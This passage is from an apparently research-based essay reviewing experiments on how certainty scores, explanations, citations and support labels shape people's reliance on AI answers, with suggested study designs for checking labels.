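The certainty score influenced people more than their own accounts suggest. They used the verdict 62.6 per cent of the time when certainty was above 50 per cent and 46.5 per cent when it was below. But people could not use the score to tell right verdicts from wrong ones, because the researchers had chosen claims so that high and low scores were equally common among both. Some scores were also hard to interpret. The system judged one claim about windmills false "with 31% certainty", which a reader could take to mean the claim was probably true.

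People who trusted the system less used the documents more, with a correlation of −0.29. We can't tell from this whether distrust made people read or reading made them distrustful. The trust results also need careful interpretation, because Warren and colleagues report that trust correlated positively with following the AI's advice across all participants, but negatively within each of the three groups.

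### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Most AI products give links instead of showing the documents. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested the separate effects of links and explanations. They gave 308 people eight factual questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. An AI called Theta answered half of them correctly. Its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

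The researchers had prepared the answers with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine. All the links led to real, relevant and generally accurate pages.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Own answer right, over all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
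| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column is the average for right and wrong AI answers. Explanations made people agree more with both. Links alone made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, which is what a support label is meant to do.

Which version works best depends on how often the AI is right. Adding an explanation to the links raised people's accuracy by 6.5 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a better model, the explanation would raise accuracy overall once the AI was right more than about 57 per cent of the time. Current assistants are right more often than that on most everyday questions, so the best design in this experiment may not be the best one for a company.

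Participants clicked on a link in about 26 per cent of the cases where links were available, and 189 of the 308 never clicked on any. They clicked about as often when the AI was right as when it was wrong. A useful label would direct the few checks people are willing to make towards the doubtful answers.

When the AI was wrong, people who clicked on a link answered correctly 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who didn't. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with. And 63 per cent of those who clicked still gave the wrong answer with a relevant page in front of them. A company that counts clicks as successful checks will greatly overestimate how many mistakes its employees catch.

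Links also made people more confident in their own answers when the AI was wrong, even though fewer people agreed with it. When there was no explanation, links raised confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. Someone who measured only confidence would conclude that links had made overreliance worse.

Some explanations contradicted themselves, which gave readers a reason to doubt the answer even without a label. Theta answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, then put the country's population at 213 million out of 430 million, or about half. People agreed with 69.7 per cent of the wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations and 83.3 per cent of those with consistent ones. The contradictions occurred in answers to only three questions, and Kim and colleagues hadn't assigned them at random, so the questions may account for some of the difference. The researchers suggest highlighting contradictions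 automatically, which could help the many people who missed them and would give readers a specific sentence to check.

### Citations that don't support the claim

If most people never open a link, an irrelevant one may reassure them as much as a relevant one. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in every answer. The answers had zero, one or five citations, which were search results for the answer for some participants and random links from other people's questions for the rest.

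People rated answers with citations as more trustworthy, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Ding and colleagues write in their summary that trust rose even when the citations were random. They also found that people trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant citations.

That second result is puzzling, because both kinds of citation looked the same. Each was a number in brackets, and its web address appeared only when someone moved the mouse over it. Participants did so for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or just under 10 per cent. For the other 90 per cent, they could not tell whether a citation was relevant, so any real difference must come from the few answers they checked. Participants gave the checked answers with random citations an average rating of 7.55 out of 10, no better than the 7.73 for answers without citations.

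The ratings are consistent with people trusting an answer more when it has a citation, and losing that extra trust if they check the citation and find nothing relevant. The evidence is only moderate. The test comparing zero, one and five citations treated about 3,000 ratings as separate observations, although each person gave ten, which makes chance differences between people look more reliable than they are. The experiment also measured only trust, so it can't show whether a citation led anyone to believe a false answer.

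*Search Arena* (2025) found a similar pattern in a much larger setting, where people chose between pairs of answers from AI systems that search the web. Citations that were irrelevant to a claim raised an answer's chance of being chosen almost as much as citations that supported it (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

This doesn't hold everywhere. *SciArena* (2025) found that users of a similar platform for questions about scientific literature clearly preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people judging research answers preferred fewer citations, and marked answers down when the in-text citations didn't match the reference list. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found that the number of citations no longer had a significant effect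 when both answers cited a news source.

People asking about research may be more used to judging references, or may care more about getting them right. People can also vote for an answer as the better of two without believing it. To be safe, a company should assume that some employees will take a link beside "The limit is 60 euros" as confirmation, even if the linked page is about parking. The checker should confirm that the page supports the claim before the assistant displays the link.

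### What an unmarked claim seems to mean

Labels may also affect how people treat claims that don't have one. If the assistant marks only doubtful claims, and its answer has one warning among five sentences, the employee may assume that somebody has checked the other four.

The best-known evidence comes from news headlines. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, found that putting warnings on some false headlines made people rate the headlines without warnings as more accurate. They explain that people treat a false story without a warning as though it had passed a check. 1cademy's *The implied truth effect*, a weak source because it is a set of notes on the first of their experiments, reports that this effect was almost a third the size of the warning's effect on the headlines that carried it.

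If belief in each unmarked false claim rises by about a third as much as belief in each marked one falls, warnings reduce overall belief in false claims only when the checker marks more than a quarter of them. Suppose belief falls by 9 points for each marked false claim and rises by 3 points for each unmarked one. If the checker marks 10 of 40 false claims, the total fall is 10 × 9 = 90 points and the total rise is 30 × 3 = 90, so they cancel out. Belief in unmarked true claims may also rise, which would be a benefit.

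A newer study of social media posts, *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), found something similar with labels about images instead of claims. Some posts carried a label showing that the picture was AI-generated. When these labels were in use, participants were more likely to believe false claims that came with a human-made picture. The label concerned only the picture's origin, so its absence was not evidence of whether the claim was true.

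Experiments with AI answers give less clear results. In the 2024 experiment on "I'm not sure" and "it's not clear", hedging half of the answers didn't lead people to accept more of the unhedged wrong answers. This may be because a hedge raises doubts about the whole system, whereas a fact-checker's warning suggests that someone competent is checking. A support label from a separate checker is more like the fact-checker's warning.

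The red shading in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment may have worked this way. They suggest that it reassured people locally, and a few red words could make the rest of an answer look safe. They didn't test this, but it would explain why showing uncertainty made people agree more.

Labelling every claim avoids the part of the problem caused by unlabelled claims, but it also explicitly endorses any claim that the checker wrongly labels "supported". If the checker covers only some claims, because it skips opinions or can't translate a sentence, the assistant should mark the rest "not checked".

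### Saving a check or replacing it

When people check less after seeing a label, they may be skipping checks they didn't need, or they may be relying on the label instead of checking. A count of clicks can't show which is happening.

Suppose an assistant makes 100 claims, of which 20 are wrong. The checker labels 75 "supported", including 5 wrong ones, and the other 25 "indeterminate", including 15 wrong ones. Assume for now that anyone who checks a wrong claim finds the mistake.

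| Group | Claims checked | Mistakes found | Mistakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels, checks 40 claims at random | 40 | 8 | 12 |
| Checks every "indeterminate" claim and nothing else | 25 | 15 | 5 |
| Checks 10 "indeterminate" claims and takes the rest on trust | 10 | 6 | 14 |

Compared with the group without labels, both groups with labels check less, but one finds nearly twice as many mistakes and the other finds fewer. In both labelled groups, 60 per cent of checks reveal a mistake, so neither that share nor the fact that they check less distinguishes the two.

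An experiment has to record how often people check right claims and wrong claims under each label, as well as their final answers. Wrong claims labelled "supported" are the most informative. If people who see the labels accept more of these claims than people who see the same claims without labels, the label has replaced some checks that would have caught the mistake. Researchers need to deliberately include enough of these claims, because a good checker will rarely label a wrong claim "supported".

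A company that labels answers also needs to know how much opening the source improves people's answers. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, most people who clicked on a link after a wrong answer from the AI still got the question wrong, but they had chosen to click and may have differed from those who didn't. Requiring a random half of the participants to open the source would remove that self-selection. If the required check barely improves their answers, people lose little by skipping it, and the company should make the source easier to understand before trying to get more people to open it.

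Labels save effort only if reading them and checking the remaining claims takes less time than checking the answer without labels. People who saw the reasoning diagram opened fewer outside sources but took about as long, so they may just have spent the time on the diagram instead of the web.

Finally, researchers could give one group accurate labels and another group poor ones, and tell each group how often each of its labels is right. People who use labels to decide what to check should check "supported" claims more often when the labels are poor. If both groups check equally little, they are trusting the word "supported" regardless of how often it is right, and the company can't count on its employees to notice when the checker gets worse.
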